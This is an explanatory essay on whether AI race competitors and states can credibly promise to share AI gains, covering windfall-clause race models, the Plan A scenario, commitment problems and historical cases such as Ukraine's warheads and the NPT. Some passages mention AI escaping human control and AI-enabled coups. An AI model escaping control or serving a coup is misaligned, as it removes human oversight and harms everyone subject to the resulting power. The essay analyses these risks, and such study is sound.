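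A small country with no advanced AI programme already coexists with stronger powers. It would need income, access to useful systems, and help defending against cyberattacks and biological weapons. A few votes in a large organisation would add little to its safety, although a group of small countries might use their combined votes to protect their payments.

Allies that make essential parts of the AI supply chain can ask for more. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose chipmaking machines nobody else can currently replace. Intelsat's European members had less to withhold and still obtained votes, technical data and a promise of better terms. Allies like the Netherlands could reasonably demand a role in the custody of the AI as well.

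A nuclear-armed rival needs to know that its deterrent and its government will survive, and no share of the wealth can replace that. It might not need an equal vote on everything, since a veto over a short list of AI uses, such as disabling its nuclear forces or interfering in its politics, would cover its worst fears while requiring the leader to give up less. The rival would also need to be able to detect forbidden uses, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

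*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that rival states might not need to share control. The paper argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, threatens each racer with war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. If inspectors could confirm that neither side was building superintelligence, neither would need a say in running the other's AI. A promised share of the wealth would then only have to make up for the economic growth and medicines that both had postponed.

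## Would the leader sign, and when?

The racers must first agree to share wealth or control, and whoever expects to win gives up the most by agreeing. In the example where the winner of a prize of 100 hands 30 to the loser, two evenly matched labs each expect 50 with or without the promise. A lab with an 80% chance of winning expects 80 without the promise and 62 with it, while the other lab's expectation rises from 20 to 38.

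The favourite may still sign if the agreement prevents a dangerous race. Suppose it thinks that both labs would rush without an agreement, that rushing would not change their odds of winning, and that an agreement would remove the danger. It gains by signing only if it puts the chance of disaster in a race above 22.5%. For a lab with a 60% chance of winning, the threshold is only 10%, and a lab with even odds would sign to avoid any danger. A bargain is therefore easiest while nobody knows who will win. It gets harder as a favourite emerges, unless the favourite also becomes more afraid of disaster.

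### Adding a windfall clause to the race

Bova and colleagues study this bargain by adding a windfall clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the laggard's enmity. The pledged share, τ (tau), is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives to agreed causes. Donation enmity, d, is how bad it is for a firm when the money goes to those causes. When d is 0, a firm likes the gift as much as having the money, and when d is 1, the gift is as bad as losing the money in a disaster.

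If the AI works, the winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and values the gift at τ(1 − d), so winning is worth 1 − τd. A loser values what the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − e), where e is enmity, and values the gift at the same τ(1 − d). Losing is therefore worth (1 − τ)e less than winning. Dividing that gap by the value of winning gives the effective enmity under the clause:

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

The clause multiplies enmity by a fraction that shrinks as the pledge grows, if d is below 1. When d is 1, the fraction is 1 and the clause changes nothing, which matches the earlier result for labs that care only about their own earnings.

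Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.2. Without a clause, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. For the leader to be completely safe, effective enmity has to fall to 0.2, the size of the lead, which takes a pledge of about 65%. The leader then expects about 0.87 and the laggard 0.70. The leader more than doubles its payoff despite giving away nearly two thirds of the prize, because its AI is now certain to work and it values each donated dollar at 80 cents.

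The 10.5% that O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule takes from a firm earning 2% of world output would raise safety only from 0.40 to 0.44.

A leader can be less willing to sign a small pledge than a large one. If donation enmity is 0.6 in the same race, any pledge below about 56% leaves the leader worse off than having no clause, because the extra safety doesn't make up for the money. A pledge of 79% makes the leader completely safe and raises its payoff from 0.40 to 0.53. The leader might therefore refuse a modest clause that negotiators offered as a first step.

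The answer depends on d, which the model sets to the same value for every firm. Larks objected to the windfall clause because the winner's managers would choose the causes. The winner might then value the gift as much as its own money, while the loser dislikes it as much as the rival's victory, at 0.5. In that case, the gap between winning and losing stays at 0.5 whatever the size of the pledge, and the race is as dangerous as it would be without one.

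### What the firms would accept

Bova and colleagues first suppose that the firms choose the clause before they know their capabilities. If they pledge the whole prize, there is nothing left to race for, so every firm chooses complete safety and expects a payoff of 1 − d, where d is donation enmity. A firm signs if this exceeds its average payoff in an ordinary race. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the ordinary race has a 23% chance of disaster and gives each firm an average payoff of 0.58. Firms therefore sign a full pledge if donation enmity is below about 0.42.

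The limit rises as the race gets more dangerous. By the same formula, it is 0.54 with three firms instead of two, and 0.56 with two firms and a maximum capability of 1. Both exceed the enmity of 0.5, so the firms would sign even if they disliked the causes more than they disliked a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues warn against making a race more dangerous to collect signatures, because the world would be worse off if the talks then failed.

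In this model, the chance of a windfall doesn't affect whether the leader would sign. The cost of the pledge and the benefit of a safer race both arise only if somebody builds the AI, so a higher chance of a windfall increases both in proportion. This partly answers the worry that the clause has become too expensive for the leading labs, but only if a board counts helping to avoid a disaster as a gain for its shareholders and no firm can earn a windfall without risking that disaster.

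Once everyone knows who is ahead, the leader accepts some clause if d is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the winner's safety without a clause. In the worked case that limit is about 0.71. Any clause that benefits the leader benefits the laggard too, so the leader's consent is the one that matters. The pledge the leader would choose is the smallest that makes it completely safe, which is (1 − s)/(1 − ds). With enmity at 0.5 and donation enmity at 0.2, it changes with the lead as follows:

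| Lead | Safety without a clause | Pledge the leader would choose | Leader's payoff, without and with the clause | Laggard's payoff, without and with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.20, 0.83 | 0.10, 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 65% | 0.40, 0.87 | 0.20, 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 24% | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 1, no clause | 0.50, no clause |

A leader that is 0.5 ahead can take full safety precautions without fear of being overtaken. A clause to share its gains would only cost it money, so it refuses to sign, although the laggard would still like one.

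In the model, that refusal does not reduce safety, because the leader is careful anyway. A real leader, however, might be wrong to think it was that far ahead. If its true lead were 0.2 and it chose complete safety, the laggard would do better to overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8 than to settle for a payoff of 0.5. The leader would lose the race, and the chance of disaster would be about 20%.

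### Staying in the agreement

A firm that signs alone gives up money and leaves its rivals free to race. Bova and colleagues avoid this with an assurance contract, in which the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it. Each firm then only has to decide whether it prefers everyone joining to nobody joining. The contract also protects signatories from losing investors to labs that stay out. But any competitor can block the clause by refusing to sign, and a leader that feels safe in its lead would do so.

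The paper calls an early clause credible because firms would usually still accept one after learning their capabilities, and so would have no reason to leave halfway through the race. Its assumptions support this claim less well than its wording suggests. In the standard case of two firms and a maximum capability of 2, the lead is 0.5 or more in 56% of races, and a leader that far ahead would be better off without any clause. If the firms had pledged everything at a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader would expect a payoff of 0.8 and would want to leave whenever its lead exceeded 0.4, which happens in 64% of races. In their averages, Bova and colleagues treat a leader that is already safe as willing to accept a donation enmity of up to 0.5, although their analysis of that case shows that any clause would leave it worse off.

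The claim is stronger for close and hostile races. With a maximum capability of 1, the leader would want to leave in 36% of races, and this falls to 4% if enmity is also 1.

Even a leader that prefers the clause to no clause would want to weaken it. A leader that is 0.2 ahead would rather give 65% than everything, because that would raise its payoff from 0.80 to 0.87, while cutting the laggard's from 0.80 to 0.70. Bova and colleagues think that allowing renegotiation might make the clause more credible, but they do not model it.

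Their result covers only departures during the race. Bova and colleagues assume in their payoffs that a winner pays what it owes, though they acknowledge O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a winner could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They reply that firms have so much to gain that they have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but that incentive doesn't show that such ways exist.

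### Why China might want a deal

Plan A, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed recent attempt to imagine such a bargain between states. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, the United States and China would agree to regulate AI jointly in the late 2020s. Each would audit the other's data centres, and both would raise a common ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

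The plan predicts that China would accept because it shares American fears about AI and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit it. The United States has more to lose, but the plan assumes its acceptance. The scenario stipulates that American leaders are wise and far-sighted, and requires only the other countries to behave realistically.

Even the trailing country might not sign. An online critique of the plan, *AI 2040*, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. Its author doubts that China would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent its own decline. The American lead might shrink or not be enough for dominance, and even if it lasted and was enough, China might not see the danger.

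One of the plan's authors replied that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the case for China signing would be much weaker and the case for the United States signing would be stronger.

Both governments might also be optimistic about winning. In the example of the 100 prize, suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 80% and Beijing puts its own at 50%. Washington would expect to lose 18 on balance from the promise of 30, and Beijing would expect to gain nothing. Only fear of disaster could then persuade either of them to sign.

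### Why the United States might not

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer less capable AI under their own control.

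Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives figures for the American objection. Before the deal, the United States would have 80% of the world's AI computing power and China 8%. By 2040, the United States would have 35% and China 20%, and China would know every published algorithm. If the agreement collapsed, China would be much better placed to win than today. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI taking over by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but it wants versions that do more to keep the present balance.

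A confident leader may also prefer to lengthen its lead. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped evasion of chip export controls and the copying of American models through distillation. It says such a lead would also help American efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a long enough lead removes the leader's reason to promise anything. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that the size of the lead affects whether a pact can prevent a race.

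### When the laggard is the one who refuses

A laggard that wants a deal may still be tempted to race if the leader slows down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but winning that way carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one allows catastrophe to be worse than losing. It scores a safe win as 1 and measures the harm of catastrophe on the same scale.

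The table applies their formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing. Greater uncertainty about the technology makes a lead matter less.

| Situation | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2, catastrophe costs 2 | Pauses | Races |
| The same, but catastrophe costs 4 | Pauses | Pauses |
| Lead of 0.2, catastrophe costs 2, twice the uncertainty | Pauses | Pauses |
| Level rivals, catastrophe costs 2 | Pauses only if the rival does | Pauses only if the rival does |
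| Level rivals, catastrophe costs 1 | Races | Races |

In the top row, the leader will probably win without racing, so it has little reason to take the risk. The laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful rival. A binding pause would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.51 to 0.88 and lower the laggard's from 0.21 to 0.12, so here only the leader wants the agreement.

A promise to share could settle this case. The calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's formulas. If the winner promised the loser a fifth of the prize, pausing would be worth slightly more to the laggard than racing, at 0.272 against 0.268. The leader would sign because the promise would stop the laggard from gambling, raising the leader's expected payoff from 0.51 to 0.73. For a state that fears subjugation more than poverty, the fifth would have to include some control as well as money.

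Both governments' estimates of the danger matter as much as the size of the lead. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, citing the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks that November, and opinion polls. But the polls are of Americans, and a government gives up much less by signing a declaration than by stopping a training run.

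A government that is only moderately worried also has to consider what happens if the agreement fails. Friedman reports that Plan A estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Computing power would keep growing in the meantime, and Forethought calculates that a breakdown in 2033 would make AI's rapid self-improvement about 25 times faster than without the deal. That would hardly matter to a leader who thought unrestrained development was 99% likely to kill everyone, but one who put the likelihood at 10% could reasonably conclude that a failed agreement was worse than none.

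## Why would a winner pay once nobody can make it pay?

Racers promise before the race ends to share the gains, but payment is due only afterwards. By then the winner may need nothing from its rival, and refusing to pay may do it little harm. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem. Two parties may both prefer a bargain to a fight, but they can't rely on it because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break it.

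### A bargain made under the old balance of power

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers concerns a state whose rival is growing stronger. The rival can sincerely offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the weaker state will have to give way. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a chance, because it fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" later.

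The bargain fails even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other, because no court or police force can enforce it. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But a stronger Russia would have pressed anyway, so the promise wasn't worth making. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

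Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change in power has to be. In his model, two parties divide something valuable in every period, and each can take a share by force, but doing so destroys part of the total. Neither party will accept less than it could get by force, so the most it can credibly promise to leave the other is whatever it could not take for itself.

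Suppose two states divide 100 a year, and one of them then builds very advanced AI. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Before the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner could secure by force | 40 | 90 |
| What the loser could secure by force | 40 | 5 |
| Most the winner can credibly leave to the loser | 60 | 10 |

A promise to pay the loser 30 a year is believable under the first balance of power but worthless under the second. In Powell's terms, bargaining breaks down because the winner's position has improved by 50, which is more than the 20 the two sides together would originally have saved by not fighting.

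A slow change in power is much less dangerous, since the two sides can adjust the terms as they go. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and both states are patient, Powell's condition is met only if one side's chance of winning a war jumps by more than 25 percentage points. Advanced AI might cause such a jump. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the second half of the progress takes only about three months.

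A laggard that slows its AI programme gives up some of the power that made the leader bargain with it. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when it refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant largely because they expected Stalin to use the advantage the islands gave him to demand more.

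The same problem arises inside countries. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote when they could have bought off unrest with money. They answered that "current transfers do not ensure future transfers". Acemoglu (2026) explains in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* that citizens can threaten a revolution only when they manage to organise, and that an elite that promises redistribution at such a moment will reconsider once the danger has passed. Extending the vote addressed this problem by changing who would make the later decisions.

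In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu argues that, in general, no outside agency can hold rulers to their promises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed this commitment problem when it explained why it gave the economics prize to Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson.

A laggard's ability to race gives it leverage, much as the ability to revolt gives citizens leverage. The laggard can get a good offer while the race is on, but it loses that leverage when the race ends. Citizens can at least organise again, but a loser facing a rival with a decisive advantage may never be able to race again.

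### How likely must payment be?

For the two equal labs, with a 20% added chance of disaster, an equal split deters racing only if the winner is at least about 58% likely to pay. That threshold changes with the danger:

| Added chance of disaster from racing | Amount the loser must expect | Lowest chance of payment at which an equal split deters racing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 29% |
| 25% | 22 | 44% |
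| 20% | 29 | 58% |
| 5% | 46 | 91% |
| None | 50 | 100% |

The less a lab fears disaster, the more certain it has to be of payment.

In theory, a winner could make up for its rivals' doubts by promising them more than half of the gains. A 40% chance of receiving 75 is worth 30, which is just enough. But a winner saves more by breaking a larger promise, so rivals would probably think payment less likely.

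The calculation also assumes that a lab pays whether it won honestly or by cheating. A lab that secretly broke an agreement on speed might well refuse to pay too. Suppose a cheater would keep the whole prize if it won, while its honest rival would still pay it L if the rival won. Cheating is then worth 0.8 × (80 + 0.2L), or 64 + 0.16L, while restraint is still worth 50. Raising L makes cheating more attractive, so to slow a race, the promise has to bind labs that cheat, and they are the least likely to keep it.

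### Four kinds of victory

Powell's reasoning implies that a winner acting only in its own interest will pay no more than refusal would cost it. That cost depends on what it has won:

| Winner | What refusing to pay could still cost it |
|---|---|
| A rich firm that is subject to the courts | Lawsuits, seizure of its assets, new taxes |
| A firm stronger than its own government | Action by other governments, suppliers or its own staff |
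| A state with a temporary lead | Lost trade and allies, and retaliation when rivals catch up |
| A state with a decisive advantage | Nothing that outsiders can impose |

A contract works much as intended against the first kind of winner, because a court can order payment and seize assets. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a firm that refused to share might not keep the money anyway, because extreme wealth alongside mass unemployment could create "immense political pressure to tax or expropriate". That pressure gives the firm a reason to pay its own public, but not a losing lab.

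The courts may be unable to enforce the clause against the second kind of firm, which could bribe or threaten officials, as O'Keefe and colleagues concede. The clause would weaken the firm slightly by taking some of its money, but they accept that this can't prevent such abuses. Other governments could still seize the firm's foreign assets if they were strong enough and the home government did not protect it.

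No court can make a state with a temporary lead pay, but the state will have to deal with its rivals as equals again once the lead ends. If it stops paying this year, they can withhold minerals or close their markets to it, and later they can refuse to share their own discoveries. These threats matter less the longer the state expects to stay ahead. It also has a reason to use the lead to make itself permanently stronger, for instance by sabotaging its rivals' AI programmes.

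Repeated dealings usually support cooperation because a cheated party can retaliate later, but a decisive advantage can remove that threat. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, since a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. A state that survives but can never again threaten the winner is in much the same position. Rendall and colleagues describe a decisive advantage as a possible move from anarchy to hierarchy. They add that if the AI escaped human control, it might itself end up at the top of that hierarchy, and the winning state's promises would then mean nothing.

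Racers don't know in advance whether the winner will be one that others can still punish or one with a decisive advantage. Suppose they expect the first kind to pay 95% of the time and the second 10% of the time. An equal split then deters racing only if they put the chance of a decisive advantage below about 43%. Even that threshold is too high, because a loser facing the second kind of winner has more to fear than a missed payment.

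### If no advantage turns out to be decisive

Fearon has since argued that advanced AI is unlikely to give any state that kind of power over a nuclear-armed rival ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND and Perry World House, 2025).

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI leader could escape this threat only by destroying a rival's weapons in a single strike or by building a nearly perfect defence. A strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores all at once. That would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The rival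 could also use decoys and cut its control systems off from outside networks. Against a missile defence, it could send missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle weapons in.

Fearon also thinks that even superintelligent AI would face limits that more thinking could not remove. For example, it could not predict a general's private coin toss. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories, trained users and thousands of decisions by people who disagree, and the delay would give rivals time to respond.

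If he is right, payment becomes an ordinary problem between states that can hurt each other but have no court above them. The stakes of the race would also be lower. Suppose a losing state kept its independence and valued that at 20, on a scale where winning is worth 100. With a 20% added chance of disaster, it would need a payment of only 15 to hold back. If it valued its independence at 41 or more, it would need no payment.

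Nuclear weapons are much better for protecting a loser than for collecting money, though. Fearon observes that America's enormous superiority has given it no noticeable ability to make North Korea give up its weapons programme. A nuclear-armed loser would probably have just as much trouble collecting its share of AI profits, because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a late payment. In Fearon's account, a crisis between nuclear powers works like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the result depends heavily on who cares more. That helps a state defending its survival much more than one demanding money.

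Fearon's argument also covers fewer losers than a sharing promise would need to, because it doesn't protect countries without nuclear weapons, and a losing lab has no deterrent of its own. He also makes two exceptions. His reasoning would fail if AI allowed effective mind control and one side got it first, and a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's communications might greatly help conventional attacks for a while. He considers a disarming nuclear strike unlikely to succeed but not impossible.

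Even if Fearon is right about the technology, racers may believe something else and act on it. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders think it can do. A racer that is behind and expects the winner to be unstoppable will trust the winner's promise less, and a racer that is ahead and expects to be unstoppable will see less reason to make one.

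### Reasons to pay anyway

People often keep promises that nobody can enforce. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of the idea that people who can bargain freely will agree on efficient policies whoever holds power. As theory predicts, participants did better when they had more ways to commit themselves, but when they had few, they cooperated more than the model predicted. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a state would behave after winning an AI race, but the result suggests that the chance of voluntary payment is above zero.

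The most common reason for optimism is that payment would cost a very rich winner almost nothing. If the world economy grew twentyfold and the winner controlled nearly all of it, for example, a fixed sum equal to 1% of its wealth would match the entire income of a country that produces a fifth of world output today. The argument is weaker for a fixed share, because on the logarithmic scale that Drexler uses, giving away 30% of one's wealth reduces satisfaction by the same amount however rich one is. A winner might therefore willingly keep a loser at today's standard of living while breaking a promise to split the gains. A winner that could easily pay might also choose not to. Rich countries could easily afford more foreign aid than they give, which is well under 1% of their national income.

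A winner's leaders might pay because they think it is right. This reason applies however complete the victory, since it doesn't depend on anyone else's power. But rivals have trouble judging whether the leaders are sincere, because each side in a race has an incentive to sound principled. The leaders' past conduct is also little guide to how they will behave with far more power than they have ever held.

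Citizens or allies might insist on payment if they can still remove the leaders or withhold something important. But voters are more likely to demand a share for themselves than for a defeated foreign power, and advanced AI could weaken voters' hold on the government. In a footnote, Fearon's essay cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on coups in which a head of state or the head of an AI project controls an AI workforce loyal to one person. Such a leader would no longer need the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

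The winner may also still need other people. If Fearon is right about how slowly ideas become working factories and weapons, the winner will depend on foreign chips, minerals and customers for years. That is a solid reason to pay, because refusing would hurt the winner, but it will pay only those who supply what it lacks. A defeated AI lab with nothing else to sell would get nothing this way. A country that makes essential chip equipment might do well until the winner learns to make its own.

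Reputation matters to a winner that expects to make more bargains. O'Keefe and colleagues think a windfall clause would bring a firm goodwill, attract researchers and make governments less likely to tax or seize its profits. They add that these benefits would begin when the firm signs, long before it owes much money. The firm therefore has a reason to sign, but it will already have enjoyed years of goodwill by the time the large payments fall due. Its remaining reason to pay is that default would make later deals harder, and a winner with a decisive advantage may not need later deals.

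A promise to share AI gains might have to last for decades, so each reason also has to survive a change of leader:

| Reason to pay | Does it still work if the winner has a decisive advantage? | Does it survive a change of leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment is cheap | Yes, for a leader who has some wish to pay | The cost stays low, but the new leader must also wish to pay |
| The leaders' values | Yes | Only if the new leader shares them |
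| Citizens or allies insist | Only while the leaders depend on them | Yes, while they keep that power |
| The winner needs others | No, once it can supply itself | Yes, while the need lasts |
| Reputation | Hardly | Yes, if the new leader still has bargains to make |

Some reasons for a winner to pay would still hold after a change of leader, but these mostly depend on other people still having power over the winner. The reasons that would hold even if the winner had a decisive advantage depend on what one leader, or a small group, happens to want.

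Suppose a winner with a decisive advantage starts paying, and each new leader has an 80% chance of continuing the payments. If payments never restart once they stop, and each leader serves for the same length of time, a rival can expect to collect about 74% of the total promised over the first four leaders' terms and 56% over the first seven. The 56% is slightly below the 58% that the two labs needed for an equal split.

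## How have earlier promises to share gains been kept?

Governments have often asked others to give something up in return for protection or a later share of the gains. The five cases here concern nuclear weapons, seabed minerals, vaccines and climate funding. Their terms and results are on record, but they are prominent bargains rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often such promises are kept in general.

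### Fuel and assurances for Ukraine's warheads

About 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, according to *Getting Rid of Nukes* (Brookings, 2014) by Steven Pifer, an American official who worked on removing them. Ukraine agreed to give up all the warheads in return for two different kinds of promise.

One earlier promise was to pay Ukraine in reactor fuel for giving up its nuclear warheads. The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) gave Russia ten months to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and gave Ukraine the same ten months to send Russia at least 200 warheads for dismantling. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the costs. Ukraine risked only about a tenth of its warheads in this first step, and could have stopped the shipments if the fuel had not arrived. Pifer reports only "minor hiccups",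 and the last warheads reached Russia on 1 June 1996.

The other promise was to protect Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, published as the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force and economic coercion. The commitments had no end date and no penalty for breaking them. The three powers promised to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. For any other problem, the signatories would "consult". The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* adds that the document had no mechanism for activating the assurances or procedure for ratification.

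On 13 January 2014, Pifer described the bargain as a success for all three countries. Russia began seizing Crimea about six weeks later. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but Russia stayed away. Ukraine did not register the memorandum with the UN until that October, although the UN Charter bars a party from invoking an unregistered treaty before a UN body. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. Britain and the United States had promised to respect Ukraine's borders but had not promised to defend them, so their support for Ukraine went beyond what the memorandum required.

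Ukraine may have given up less than one would guess from the number of warheads. Pifer argues that the warheads had short shelf lives and that Ukraine could not refurbish or replace them. If so, Ukraine got fair compensation for an asset that was losing value, and the fuel was the part it could count on.

### The nuclear bargain

Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons to join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and countries able to help them develop it promised to do so. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised in Article VI to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

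The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share civilian technology has been kept better than its promise of disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives poorer members technical help, such as with cancer treatment, and countries with reactor industries have been glad to sell reactors. But the privileges of treaty members lost some of their value in 2008, when supplier countries opened nuclear trade to India, which has the bomb and never joined the treaty. Article V also promised members cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which enthusiasts hoped to use for digging canals. Countries abandoned the technique, so the promise turned out to be worthless even though nobody broke it.

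The nuclear powers' promise to disarm set no target number or deadline. The world has about 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the cuts came from bargains between Washington and Moscow. IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them, and the agency can refer violations to the Security Council, where the five nuclear powers hold vetoes. Nobody has similar authority over the nuclear powers. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only three of them accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and in 2016 the court dismissed those cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they were filed.

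The other members once had some leverage because the treaty ran for 25 years and then needed extending. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for political commitments. A conference still reviews the treaty every five years. The latest ended on 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to fail to agree on a document. The main obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were subject to inspection.

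However, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators cut or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and a successor to New START, the expired American-Russian arms treaty. They also dropped the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

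Yet most countries have kept their own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine do today. This restraint has lasted despite disappointment over Article VI, probably because countries had other, stronger reasons for it. Many rely on an American guarantee, some fear sanctions, and each is safer if its neighbours also go without nuclear weapons.

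### A seabed treaty rewritten before anyone paid

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was a package deal between naval powers, which wanted secure passage through straits, and developing countries, which wanted a share of the metals on the deep-ocean floor. It declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to manage it. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states would finance the company's first mine, and other miners would have to sell the Enterprise technology on fair terms. The Convention also limited seabed production to protect countries that mine the same metals on land.

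These were detailed legal obligations, but most of the countries that would have had to pay stayed out. The United States refused to sign, and few other industrial countries ratified. In July 1994, less than four months before the Convention took effect, the states renegotiated. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) ended members' obligations to finance any of the Enterprise's mines or sell it technology, and removed the production limits. It also cancelled the conference at which members were to review the system after mining had begun.

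Industrial countries gained more control too. The Authority's 36-member council now votes in groups, and a majority of any one group can block an important decision. The largest consumers of the metals and the largest investors in seabed mining each have a group of four, so three countries in either group can block such a decision. The agreement reserves a consumer seat for the country that had the largest economy in 1994, if it wants one. That country, the United States, has still not joined.

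Some sharing terms survived. Miners must set aside sites for the Authority, and a fund drawn from money left over after administrative costs will help developing countries whose exports suffer. But by the end of 2025 nobody had mined the area commercially, so there was nothing to share. That April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, which bypasses the Authority.

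### Vaccines in return for virus samples

Vaccine makers need samples of new flu viruses, which often come from countries that cannot afford the resulting vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. During the 2009 flu pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply. Donors promised doses to poorer countries, but the first shipments through the WHO began only in January 2010, after the pandemic had peaked in many places.

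The WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine maker that receives samples from the WHO's laboratory network signs a contract with the WHO and chooses from a list of commitments. It can, for example, donate about 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve a similar share for the WHO at affordable prices. Flu companies together also pay the WHO $28 million a year towards preparedness.

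Under the framework, companies have contracted to supply a fixed share of their vaccine when a flu pandemic occurs. The annual payments have mostly arrived. The larger promise, the vaccine itself, is still untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009 and the framework did not cover Covid-19.

Covid-19 showed that contracts of this kind are of limited use if the supplier's government wants the goods for itself. Covax, the international scheme for supplying vaccines to poorer countries, had ordered much of its early supply from the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021 the Indian government halted most vaccine exports to deal with an outbreak at home, and the company could not deliver on time.

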